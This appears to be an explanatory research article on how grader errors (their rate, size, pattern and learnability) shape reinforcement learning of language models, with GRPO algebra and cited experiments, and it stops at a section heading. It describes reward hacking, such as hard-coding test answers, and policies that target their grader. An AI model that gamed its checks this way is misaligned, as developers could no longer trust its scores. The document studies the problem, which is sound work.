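# Rate, Size, Pattern and Learnability of Grader Errors in Reinforcement Learning

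## How a grader's mistakes enter training

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and updating it so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models (programs that write text one fragment, or token, at a time) first train them to imitate text, then use reinforcement learning to make them better at mathematics, programming and other work. There are far too many scores for people to check. The AI company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that a four-week training campaign for one model generated more than 100 million attempts.

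Some of those scores are wrong, and because the update follows the score, a wrong score becomes part of what the model learns.

The *policy* is the model being trained. Given a task, it produces each possible response with some probability. The *grader*, called the "verifier" in many papers, is whatever scores the responses. It may be a program that compares a final answer with an answer key, a suite of software tests, another AI model acting as judge, a reward model that predicts human preferences, or a person. The *true reward* is the score a response would get from a grader that did exactly what its designer intended. A *false positive* is a bad response that the grader rewards, and a *false negative* is a good response that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of bad responses that the grader rewards, and the false-negative rate is the share of good responses that it rejects.

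Whether a grader has made a mistake depends on what its designer wanted to reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, points out that accepting a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but not an error if the designer wanted only the answer.

Mistakes of both sorts are common. A checker that compares strings can reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Test suites often fail the other way, because they probe only a limited set of cases. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repair tasks, in which an automated attacker found a known-wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. On 18.4% a single attempt was enough. (Those figures count tasks on which some wrong repair gets through. The share of all wrong repairs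 that get through is a different quantity, and the two are easy to mix up.)

### One round of training

Suppose a programming task asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The grader runs each submitted program on four short lists and gives a reward of 1 if all four outputs are right and 0 otherwise. The same four lists appear, with their answers, as worked examples in the task's text. A program that stores the four answers and looks them up, which we will call an answer table, will pass but be useless on every other list.

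*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of training into four steps. The policy writes a group of responses to the same task. The grader scores each one. The training software then converts each score into an *advantage*, which measures how well a response did relative to the others in its group. Finally, an update to the policy's parameters makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

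The usual formula for the advantage comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a training method that first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For response *i* with reward rᵢ,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the policy writes eight programs to compute a median. Three are correct, one is a table of the test answers, and four simply fail. A faultless grader rewards only the three correct programs. The mean reward is then 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each correct program has an advantage of +1.29 and each of the others −0.77. If the grader also accepts the answer table, the mean rises to 0.5, the advantage of each correct program drops to +1.00, and that of the answer table rises from −0.77 to +1.00. The update then reinforces the answer table as strongly as a correct program. Suppose instead that the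 grader's only mistake is a false negative. It rejects one of the three correct programs, perhaps because the program printed 3.0 where the test had 3. That program's advantage is then −0.58, and training makes it rarer.

Because advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, false positives have the strongest effect where the policy seldom succeeds. When every response in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, "however many of those rollouts were wrong", as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) puts it (a rollout is one sampled response). Suppose all eight programs fail on a harder task. If the grader scores them correctly, the group has no effect. If it wrongly accepts one, that program's advantage is +2.65, over twice what a correct program received in the error-free round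 above.

In this scheme, one grade also covers a whole response. When the grade comes at the end, the original version of GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so the update reinforces everything in the accepted program, including parts that had nothing to do with why it passed.

### Which behaviours grow

Over many rounds it is easier to follow kinds of response than single ones. Sort the responses into behaviours, and let pᵢ be the share of responses that show behaviour *i* and fᵢ the average reward that behaviour earns. The simplest account of what training does to the shares is the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use for populations under natural selection. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, state it in this form:

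rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄),

where f̄ is the average reward over all behaviours, weighted by their shares. A behaviour that earns more than the average grows, and one that earns less shrinks. The pull that above-average reward exerts in this way is *selection pressure*. Because the share multiplies everything on the right-hand side, a behaviour that the policy never produces cannot grow at all, however well it would pay. Reflection ran into this when it wanted its model to decline questions it could not answer. The starting policy rarely declined, so the developers first trained it on examples of declining, and only then could reinforcement learning make the habit more common.

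In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two personas, with roughly even odds. "Alice" answered correctly when the question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. They then ran reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers regardless of persona. The model ended up as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A-labelled questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions labelled B. The model could still answer the questions, but training had changed how often it showed each of two existing behaviours.

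### Two graders with the same error rate

Suppose the starting policy writes a correct program 40% of the time on the median task. One in twenty of its wrong programs is an answer table, so answer tables make up 3% of all responses and ordinary wrong programs make up 57%. We can compare two graders that each accept every correct program and have a false-positive rate of 5%.

The first has a fault in the machine that runs the tests. One failing program in twenty, picked by chance, goes down as a pass. The second has sound machinery, but its tests are the worked examples from the task's text, so it accepts every answer table and no other wrong program. An auditor who sampled the starting policy's wrong programs and counted the passes would find the same figure for each. The average reward is also the same, 0.43. The replicator equation tells them apart:

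| Behaviour | Starting share | Reward minus average, random grader | Reward minus average, patterned grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 40% | +0.57 | +0.57 |
| Ordinary wrong program | 57% | −0.38 | −0.43 |
| Answer table | 3% | −0.38 | +0.57 |

Answer tables become rarer under the random grader, like every other kind of wrong program, but under the patterned grader they grow at the same proportional rate as correct programs. If the equation held exactly, and if training could keep making correct programs more common, ordinary wrong programs would disappear, leaving correct programs and answer tables in their starting ratio of 40 to 3. About 7% of responses would then be answer tables. The patterned grader's false-positive rate would have risen from 5% to 100%, because the only wrong programs left would be the ones it accepts.

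Four properties of a grader's errors are at work here, and the usual talk of "noisy rewards" runs them together.

- **Error rate** is how often the grader is wrong on a stated set of responses. It is 5% of wrong programs for both graders, as long as the responses come from the starting policy.
- **Error size** is how much reward a mistaken grade adds or removes compared with the true reward. Here every false positive is worth a full point. A grader that paid a quarter-point for each test passed could make smaller mistakes.
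- **Pattern** separates the two graders. A *random error*, once the true reward is known, does not depend on the task or the response. A *systematic error* depends on some property of one or the other and recurs whenever that property does. The property of a response that sets one off is its *trigger*, in this case a stored table of answers.
- **Learnability** is whether the policy, as trained, will come to produce or avoid the trigger more often. Imagine a third grader that accepts any wrong program whose length in characters is a multiple of 20. Its false-positive rate is also about 5% and its errors follow a strict rule, but a policy would have a hard time steering by it.

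Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) report an experiment close to the comparison in the table in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on sums of decimal numbers, where a faultless grader is available, and planted errors in the grading. With no errors, the trained model solved 85.6% of test problems on a single try. It solved 84.0% when the grader accepted 20% of wrong answers at random, and 0.6% when the grader accepted any response containing the word "python". They also report that a collapse like this can occur even when the false-positive rate starts very low. The results show that the pattern of errors can matter this much, but because the errors were planted and the task was one kind of arithmetic, they give little evidence of how often natural graders have such patterns.

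### How good an approximation the rule is

Real training follows the replicator equation only roughly. Language models turn internal scores into probabilities through a function called softmax, and Hennes and colleagues showed that ordinary policy-gradient training through a softmax multiplies a behaviour's rate of change by its probability a second time. Rare behaviours therefore grow more slowly at first than the equation predicts. Rad and colleagues derive the same kind of slowdown for GRPO. When responses are split into two classes, one with probability p, the rate of change includes the factor p(1 − p) twice, while the replicator equation includes it once. The extra factor is about 0.03 for a behaviour with a probability of 3%, compared with 0.25 for one at 50%.

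Barzdukas and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of training with fixed behaviours, that when two behaviours tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more common pulls increasingly far ahead. Correct programs, starting at 40%, would therefore outgrow answer tables, starting at 3%, whereas in the plain equation both grow at the same rate. So the 7% figure is probably too high for a case like this one, and it would be too low if the exploit started out more common than correct programs.

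Training software also usually caps how far one update can move the policy, and often adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model. All behaviours share the same parameters, so an update meant for one task changes responses to others.

Still, rules of this type predict real runs fairly well. Reflection used a version with the drag included, measured how common each behaviour was and how much reward it earned before training began, and fitted one constant on a single completed run. A companion equation for the reward, with the same constant, predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Predictions based on the starting model's best results over repeated tries had a correlation of 0.46. The behaviour equation also forecast whether a given bad habit, such as needless formatting, would spread or shrink under different reward functions. A correlation of 0.79 leaves more than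 a third of the variation unexplained. The rule is a good guide to the direction of change, but it is not precise enough to forecast a behaviour's exact share.

The rule has a more general form, which shows that a behaviour can spread without any mistake by the grader. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for any measurable trait of a response:

change in the trait's average level = covariance(ω, s),

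where s is how strongly a response shows the trait and ω is the factor by which the update multiplied that response's probability. (Biologists know this as the Price equation. If the trait is simply "belongs to behaviour *i*", and ω rises in proportion to reward above the average, it reduces to the replicator equation.) Nothing in the formula requires the reward to be *about* the trait. A correlation is enough.

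One test trained a small model on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in each prompt. The grader rewarded only correct answers and made no errors. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model later followed almost every wrong suggestion. This happened because following a suggestion that is right half the time earns an average reward of 0.5, while a blind guess earns 0.25.

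### Behaviour and aim

*Reward hacking* means raising the grader's reward while true performance stalls or falls. The term describes a behaviour, which anyone with a trustworthy second measure of performance can detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a typical case in which the reward gave credit for several desirable habits separately from correctness. Late in the run, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

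*Targeting the grader*, which some papers call reward-seeking, means choosing actions by what the grader will reward and not by what the task asks for. Suppose two policies are asked to write a median function, and both submit the same table of answers to the worked examples. Training has given the first a habit of copying worked examples into code, and nothing in its computation concerns a grader. The second works out that the hidden tests are probably the printed examples and writes whatever will pass. Only the second targets its grader. Faced with a thorough test suite, it would write a correct median function, and no one could tell it from an honest policy by looking at the output. Reward hacking and targeting can therefore each occur without the other. *Physics of RL*, a forum post that models the problem mathematically, makes the same distinction between reasoning about reward and behaviours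 that earn high reward without any thought of it.

The *exploitable margin* is the expected reward from exploiting an error minus the expected reward from an honest attempt at the same task. Under the patterned grader, an answer table earns 1 and an honest attempt initially earns about 0.41, so the margin starts at about 0.59 and shrinks if honest programs improve. The claim to be tested is that a grader's errors push a policy toward targeting its grader only when this margin is positive, after accounting for the reward that honest work can still gain.

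*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes that training on outcomes is itself the main reason policies learn to track the grader, since doing so reliably leads to high reward under almost any reward function. If so, errors that earn more reward than honest work are not required. This conflicts with the claim that only such errors push a policy toward its grader. That claim is false if errors that earn no more reward than honest work still have this effect. Cases where errors earn far more reward than honest work but don't push the policy toward its grader do not refute the claim, because it does not say that such errors are sufficient.

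## Error rate: why random mistakes mostly slow learning

Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, these checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, and at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, which found that 38.5% were correct and had been rejected most often because their language, format or notation differed from the key. Acceptance depends heavily on settings, since four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites of the right answer.

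Test suites and AI judges more often accept bad work. When researchers gave HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, the measured success of some models fell by more than a quarter. For MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the survey reports 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker, against 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives for an AI judge. But the kind of grader only roughly predicts which error will be more common. Tests that AI models wrote for software repairs were defective 61.9% of the time, and the defective tests rejected the known-good repair.

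El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, measured three publicly available reward models and found that they differed in direction as well as in rate:

| Reward model | Task | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | School mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | School mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 53% | 23.3% |

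These figures hold only for the responses they were measured on, and other responses can give very different rates. El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong answers by changing numbers in correct solutions and putting bugs into correct programs, whereas a policy in training makes its own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which an AI verifier with no reference answer wrongly accepted 32% of bad answers at first, but 83% once a stronger model was writing them. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Since a policy gets stronger as it trains, a rate measured at the start may be badly out of date by the end.

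### How random errors shrink the signal

Suppose for now that all errors are random. Call the false-positive rate a, the false-negative rate b and the share of correct responses c. Rewards are 1 or 0.

1. A good response earns 1 unless the grader wrongly rejects it, so its average reward is 1 − b.
2. A bad response earns 1 only when the grader wrongly accepts it, so its average reward is a.
3. The gap between them is 1 − a − b. With a faultless grader it would be 1. This quantity is Youden's index, J: the share of good responses accepted minus the share of bad responses accepted.
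4. The average reward over all responses is c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a, which simplifies to a + Jc.
5. Subtracting that average leaves J(1 − c) for a good response and −Jc for a bad one. A faultless grader would give 1 − c and −c.

So random errors multiply both figures by J on average, which doesn't change their signs as long as J is positive. The false-positive rate has no separate effect at this stage, because it raises every reward and the average by the same amount.

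GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors also change. El Mansouri and colleagues and Rad and colleagues both work this out. If q = a + Jc is the average reward, the gap between good and bad responses, as a fraction of its error-free size, is

J × √(c(1 − c)) ÷ √(q(1 − q)).

Suppose the earlier policy, which writes a correct median function 40% of the time, is trained with a grader that accepts 20% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of correct ones. J is then 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. The average reward is 0.9 for correct programs, 0.2 for wrong ones, and 0.48 overall. After division by the standard deviation, the average advantage is +0.84 for a correct program and −0.56 for a wrong one, compared with +1.22 and −0.82 under a faultless grader. The average update therefore points in the same direction but is 69% as large.

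Grader errors slow learning more on harder tasks. If the policy succeeds only 2% of the time, the same grader leaves 24% of the force, and more than nine in ten rewards go to wrong programs. The policy still learns because any given correct program is four and a half times as likely to earn a reward as any given wrong one.

### Three regimes

Rad and colleagues put this gap into their equation for GRPO. With p as the share of wrong responses, η as the learning rate and σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the simplest version is

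rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so J alone decides the direction.

When J is above 0, wrong responses die out, but grader errors slow the process. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a faultless grader. In the equation, both runs end in the same place.

When J is 0, the grader accepts good and bad responses equally often, so on average training doesn't push the policy towards either. The policy can still drift, because each group contains only a few responses and some receive higher rewards by chance.

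When J is below 0, the grader accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than correct ones. Training then makes wrong responses more common until they dominate.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program the model wrote against the problem's tests, then randomly flipped some of the results to produce chosen false-positive and false-negative rates. They did five runs per setting, each with 1,410 updates, eight responses per problem and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The scores below are the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first try.

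| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The starting model scored 12.8%. Every grader with a positive J improved on that, the grader with J = 0 barely moved it, and a J only slightly below zero all but destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. (The collapse may owe something to the software. Rad and colleagues point out that a failing model tends to write longer responses, and that the training library gave a reward of zero to any response it had to cut off. That adds false negatives and lowers J further.)

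The experiment supports the claim about whether scores rise or fall better than the claim about where they end up. When training stopped, the runs with J = 0.3 were still five or six points behind the error-free run. They might have reached the same score with more training, but Rad and colleagues say they can't tell.

### Flipping whole questions and single grades

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the reward of every response to a randomly chosen fraction of them. They used PPO, an older method than GRPO that trains a second network to predict rewards instead of comparing responses within a group. With no reversals, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions (J = 0.2), it still reached 72.02%. At 50% (J = 0),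 the model failed to learn.

Another experiment by Lv and colleagues makes the loss of under four points weaker evidence that the model tolerates grading errors. They rewarded the same model for using phrases such as "First I need to" and did not check its answers. It peaked at 70.21% before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. They conclude that the model had already learned to reason before reinforcement learning began, and that wrong answers often contain reasoning worth rewarding. If so, most of the climb from 5% to the low seventies needs very little accurate grading, and a high final score is a poor measure of how much damage the errors did.

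Lv and colleagues reversed the grades for whole questions because they thought flipping single responses would only slow training, with little effect on the final result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tried both and found the single flips more harmful. They trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on short Python problems with three tests each, and the reward was the share of tests passed. At a flip rate of 10%, noise applied to a whole group of responses together lowered the best score by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while noise applied to responses separately lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but separate noise was more harmful for both models.

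The algebra of a whole-group flip is simple. Every 1 becomes a 0 and every 0 a 1, so each advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A,

and 1 − 2p is just J when both error rates equal p. The standard deviation of a flipped group is the same as before, so the group escapes the extra shrinkage that GRPO's division otherwise causes.

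Flipping grades individually also creates a training signal where there should be none. If all eight programs in a group fail, flipping all their grades together leaves every advantage at zero. Flipping each grade separately with 10% probability gives a 57% chance of at least one wrong pass, which, as in the earlier example, gives a wrong program a very large advantage. When all eight programs are right, as is common late in training, a single flip gives a correct program a very large negative advantage. These false signals average out over many groups, but each one adds noise to the update. Plesner and colleagues say that single flips can scramble the ranking within a group, but that this alone doesn't prove which kind of noise gives worse results.

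The paper's claims are also more cautious than its title. In its largest set of runs, with Qwen3 8B and whole-group flips, the average late score stayed within 1 point of the error-free score at the tested rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. However, the uncertainty at 20% ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the share of problems solved on a single try dropped from 81.4% to 75.6%. The model also lost a quarter-point of reward whenever it failed to produce a code block. The noise did not affect that penalty, so some of what the model learned under heavy noise could be formatting.

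### When delay becomes loss

The claim that noise only delays learning assumes that training can go on as long as it needs to. Real runs end when the budget does, so a model that learns at a third of the speed may finish with a lower score. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) tests whether more computing can make up the difference. It trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with injected errors and growing numbers of responses per problem. The accuracy gap persisted even with far more computing. This is evidence against the claim that noise only delays learning in practice. It is weaker evidence against the equation, which predicts that more training steps will make up for the errors. The experiment instead added responses per problem, which makes each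 update less noisy but does not restore the factor J.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model can make the loss permanent. The errors weaken the pull of the reward but not the pull of the penalty, so the two balance closer to where the policy began. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the balance point is always worse than with a faultless grader, and Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own equation. For the variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation, the best policy under such a penalty has a simple form:

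final odds of a correct response = starting odds × exp(J ÷ β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take the policy that starts at 40%. With β = 0.25, a faultless grader takes it to 97%, while a grader with J = 0.3 takes it only to 69%. With β = 0.05, the second grader takes it to 99.6%. So in this formula the penalty does serious harm only when it is heavy compared with J. With a light penalty, an unfinished run is the likelier reason for a low score.

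The choice of model matters at least as much. El Mansouri and colleagues trained five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, flipping grades independently, and found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points compared with error-free training. The largest loss, as expected, was for a small model (Llama-3.2-1B) with a J of only 0.1. But J doesn't explain why two models trained on the same competition problems with the same error rates (J = 0.3) had such different results. Qwen3-4B dropped from 52.2% to 24.9%, while Llama-3.2-3B went from 52.8% to 52.6%. Gupta and Joshi add that the main runs left out the usual cap on how far one update can move the policy, and that restoring it in a short test raised a noisy run by about 6 points, so part of the damage may come from the training set-up.

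Lv and colleagues report an even more extreme case, in which Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero on MATH-500 when they reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was then 0.4 and the equation predicts slow improvement. They blame the model's weak reasoning ability, since it also did poorly without noise. That is plausible, because a policy that seldom succeeds gets few deserved rewards to offset the accidental ones, as in the 2% example above. It can't be a general weakness of Llama models, though, because the noise did little harm to Llama-3.2-3B.

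Graders with the same J can also do different amounts of harm. In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, two graders both had J = 0.3, but the model trained with only false positives finished 1.4 points behind the one trained with only false negatives. They present this as support for their theory's predictions about late training, but the theory predicts the opposite order. According to the theory, the share of wrong responses eventually falls as 1/t², where t is training time, if there are no false negatives, and only as 1/t if there are some, so the model trained with only false positives should eventually do better.

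What happens early in training offers a better explanation. When most responses are wrong, false positives create many more stray rewards than false negatives remove good ones, and this swells the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Suppose that the model solves every problem 12.8% of the time, its starting average, and writes eight responses to each. The gap in average advantage between good and bad responses is then 33% of its error-free size with only false negatives and 27% with only false positives. Real problems differ in difficulty, so this is a rough estimate, but it gives the order that the experiment found. (Plesner and colleagues tried unequal rates as well. Their design can't settle the matter, because they drew the two kinds of error once for a whole group, and swapping the rates then leaves the advantages unchanged.)

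All of this depends on the errors being random, and real graders' errors often are not. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges that predicted whether each program would pass. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its best score was 0.704, and the score then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. If errors are random at a fixed rate, the average reward is a + Jc, so when J is positive the reward can rise only if the policy improves. The result therefore suggests that the smaller judge's errors did not fit this description, but it is only suggestive, because there was one run per judge and the rewards and scores came from different problems. It is consistent with the planted "python" error of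 Egashira and colleagues, where the damage came from the pattern of the mistakes rather than their rate.

### Gains from random rewards

One well-known result seems to contradict the rule. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. That makes J zero, so the equation predicts no systematic improvement. Yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi's review of the dispute that followed, models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

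Shao and colleagues attribute this to the cap on updates. If the cap limits each change in a token's probability to 20%, a token with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6% in one update, while a token at 90% would reach 100% before it hit the limit. The cap therefore limits increases for rare tokens but never for very common ones. Random updates no longer cancel out, and the policy drifts toward whatever it already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing something like computer code, which works well for it, so doing this more often raises its score.

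Other researchers suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On problems Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. If training only made a model more likely to give answers it had memorised, its score would rise without any improvement in its reasoning.

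A third group argues that the bias from the cap is too small to teach a model anything. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and they attribute the effect to the model's initial strength. Their explanation contradicts the one based on the cap but is easier to reconcile with memorisation, since both could be true of different models. The studies used different prompts, caps and models, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

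I would not give up the J analysis over this, and the other experiments at J = 0 are part of the reason.

J measures how strongly the rewards favour correct responses over incorrect ones. Using general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, Rad and colleagues saw a gain of only 0.6 points on code, and Lv and colleagues saw no learning when the grading was reversed on half the questions. A benchmark score can also rise because a model adopts a habit that suits the benchmark or recalls a problem it has seen before, and neither requires a grader that can distinguish right from wrong. This is also a reason to be cautious about reports of tolerance to noise, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

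## Error size: how much reward a mistake is worth

The rules above for random errors assume pass/fail grading, where every mistake is worth one point. Many graders score on a scale, so one mistake can be worth a hundred times as much as another.

Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1. One grader adds 10 undeserved points to one response in 1,000, and another adds 0.1 points to one response in 10. Both add 0.01 points per response on average, so you can't distinguish them by average error.

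The two graders behave very differently in *best-of-N selection*, in which a model writes N responses to a task and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 1,000, the chance that the first grader makes its 10-point error on at least one response is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The developer then keeps a misgraded response however bad it is, because no correctly graded response can score above 1. The second grader makes about 100 errors in the same sample, but the response kept is never more than 0.1 points worse than the best one. With N = 10, the chance of a 10-point error is only about 1%.

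*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If two graders differ only in the top fraction δ of their scores, the average true reward of their best-of-N choices differs by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ times the range of true rewards. With δ = 0.001, that limit is 1% of the range for N = 10 and 63% for N = 1,000. A fault in the top thousandth of scores therefore has little effect until N reaches about a thousand.

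Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. In the example, an error of 2 points would do as much harm as an error of 10, because either would put the wrongly graded response ahead of every correctly graded one.

Training also responds to the distances between scores. The penalty for drifting from the starting model is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. The best policy under such a penalty has a known form, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*:

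final probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β),

where β is again the strength of the penalty. Suppose that all responses have the same true reward, that β = 1, and that each grader makes its error on the same responses every time. The 10-point error multiplies a response's weight by about 22,000, so the affected responses go from 0.1% of the policy's output to 96%. The 0.1-point error multiplies the weight by 1.1, and its responses go from 10% to 10.9%. (If the grader instead gave the 10 points to a response picked afresh each time, the error would add a lot of noise but no steady pull.)

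### The effective size of an error in GRPO

In GRPO, the effect of an error depends on the rewards given to the other responses in the group. The earlier group of eight median programs had three correct programs, one answer table and four ordinary failures. The advantages change as follows when the grader gives the answer table too much reward.

| Undeserved reward for the answer table | Correct program | Answer table | Other wrong program |
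|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 0.1 | +1.29 | −0.60 | −0.81 |
| 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | −0.20 | +2.62 | −0.51 |

An error of 0.1 is too small to stop training from making the answer table rarer. An error of 10 raises the group's average reward above that of the correct programs, so the update makes those programs rarer.

Even a pass/fail grader makes errors of different effective sizes, because the advantage of an accepted response depends on how many of the eight responses pass. If k pass, each accepted response has an advantage of √((8 − k) ÷ k). Dr. GRPO, a variant that Gupta and Joshi describe, does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage is 1 − k/8.

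| Responses accepted, out of 8 | Advantage with division | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.125 |

A false positive that is the only accepted response in its group counts 2.65 times as much as one in a group where half the responses pass. Without division by the group's standard deviation, it counts 1.75 times as much. The same ratios apply to a false negative that is the only rejected response in its group. Dropping the division therefore reduces the effect of a lone mistake, but also that of a rare success that was graded correctly, by the same proportion.

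Dividing by the group's standard deviation can completely remove the effect of an error's size. If seven of eight responses get the same score, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65 whether it scored 0.1 or 10 points higher.

### What an extreme score is evidence of

A very high score might mean that the response is very good or that the grader made a very large error. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

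Gui and colleagues analyse the case where true rewards are bounded and the score is the true reward plus an independent error. Two responses, with true rewards of 1 and 0, illustrate their result. To score 5, the first needs an error of 4 and the second an error of 5. The table shows how many times more likely the smaller error is, for two scores and three kinds of error.

| Distribution of errors | Score of 5 | Score of 50 | Best-of-N as N grows |
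|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (the bell curve), standard deviation 1 | 90 | about 3 × 10²¹ | keeps improving |
| Laplace (exponential tails), scale 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | levels off |
| Power law, density falling as 1/t⁴ | 2.4 | 1.08 | returns to the level of a random choice |

If errors are Gaussian, the higher the score, the stronger the evidence that the response is good. But power-law errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. An error of 50 is almost as likely as one of 49 under a power law, so a score of 50 is almost no evidence of the response's quality.

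The decline can begin at a larger N than an experiment tests, so a curve that is still rising at the largest N tested may fall later. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 candidates, fairly heavy-tailed errors produced a clear peak and then a fall. With a milder heavy-tailed distribution, results were still improving steadily at 512, although in theory they must eventually decline too.

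Heavy tails also defeat the drift penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy earns as much average reward as you like with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The proof moves a little probability onto responses with enormous scores:

1. Choose a high score t and make responses that score above t more common, until they make up a fraction 10/t of the output.
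2. The average reward rises by at least about 10 points, because a fraction 10/t of responses now earns more than t.
3. The KL cost is roughly 10/t times the logarithm of how many times more common those responses became.
4. If the tail is heavy, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t rises.

For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. If the policy shifts 1% of its output to scores above 1,000, its KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.15 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). If it shifts 0.001% of its output to scores above 1,000,000, the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the probability fell exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases. The policy's true performance hardly changes, because nearly all its responses are the same as before.

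This result shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on the course of training. They also prove a more reassuring result for light-tailed errors. If these errors are independent of the true reward, and the true reward is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets the true reward grow without limit.

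### Stretching the scores

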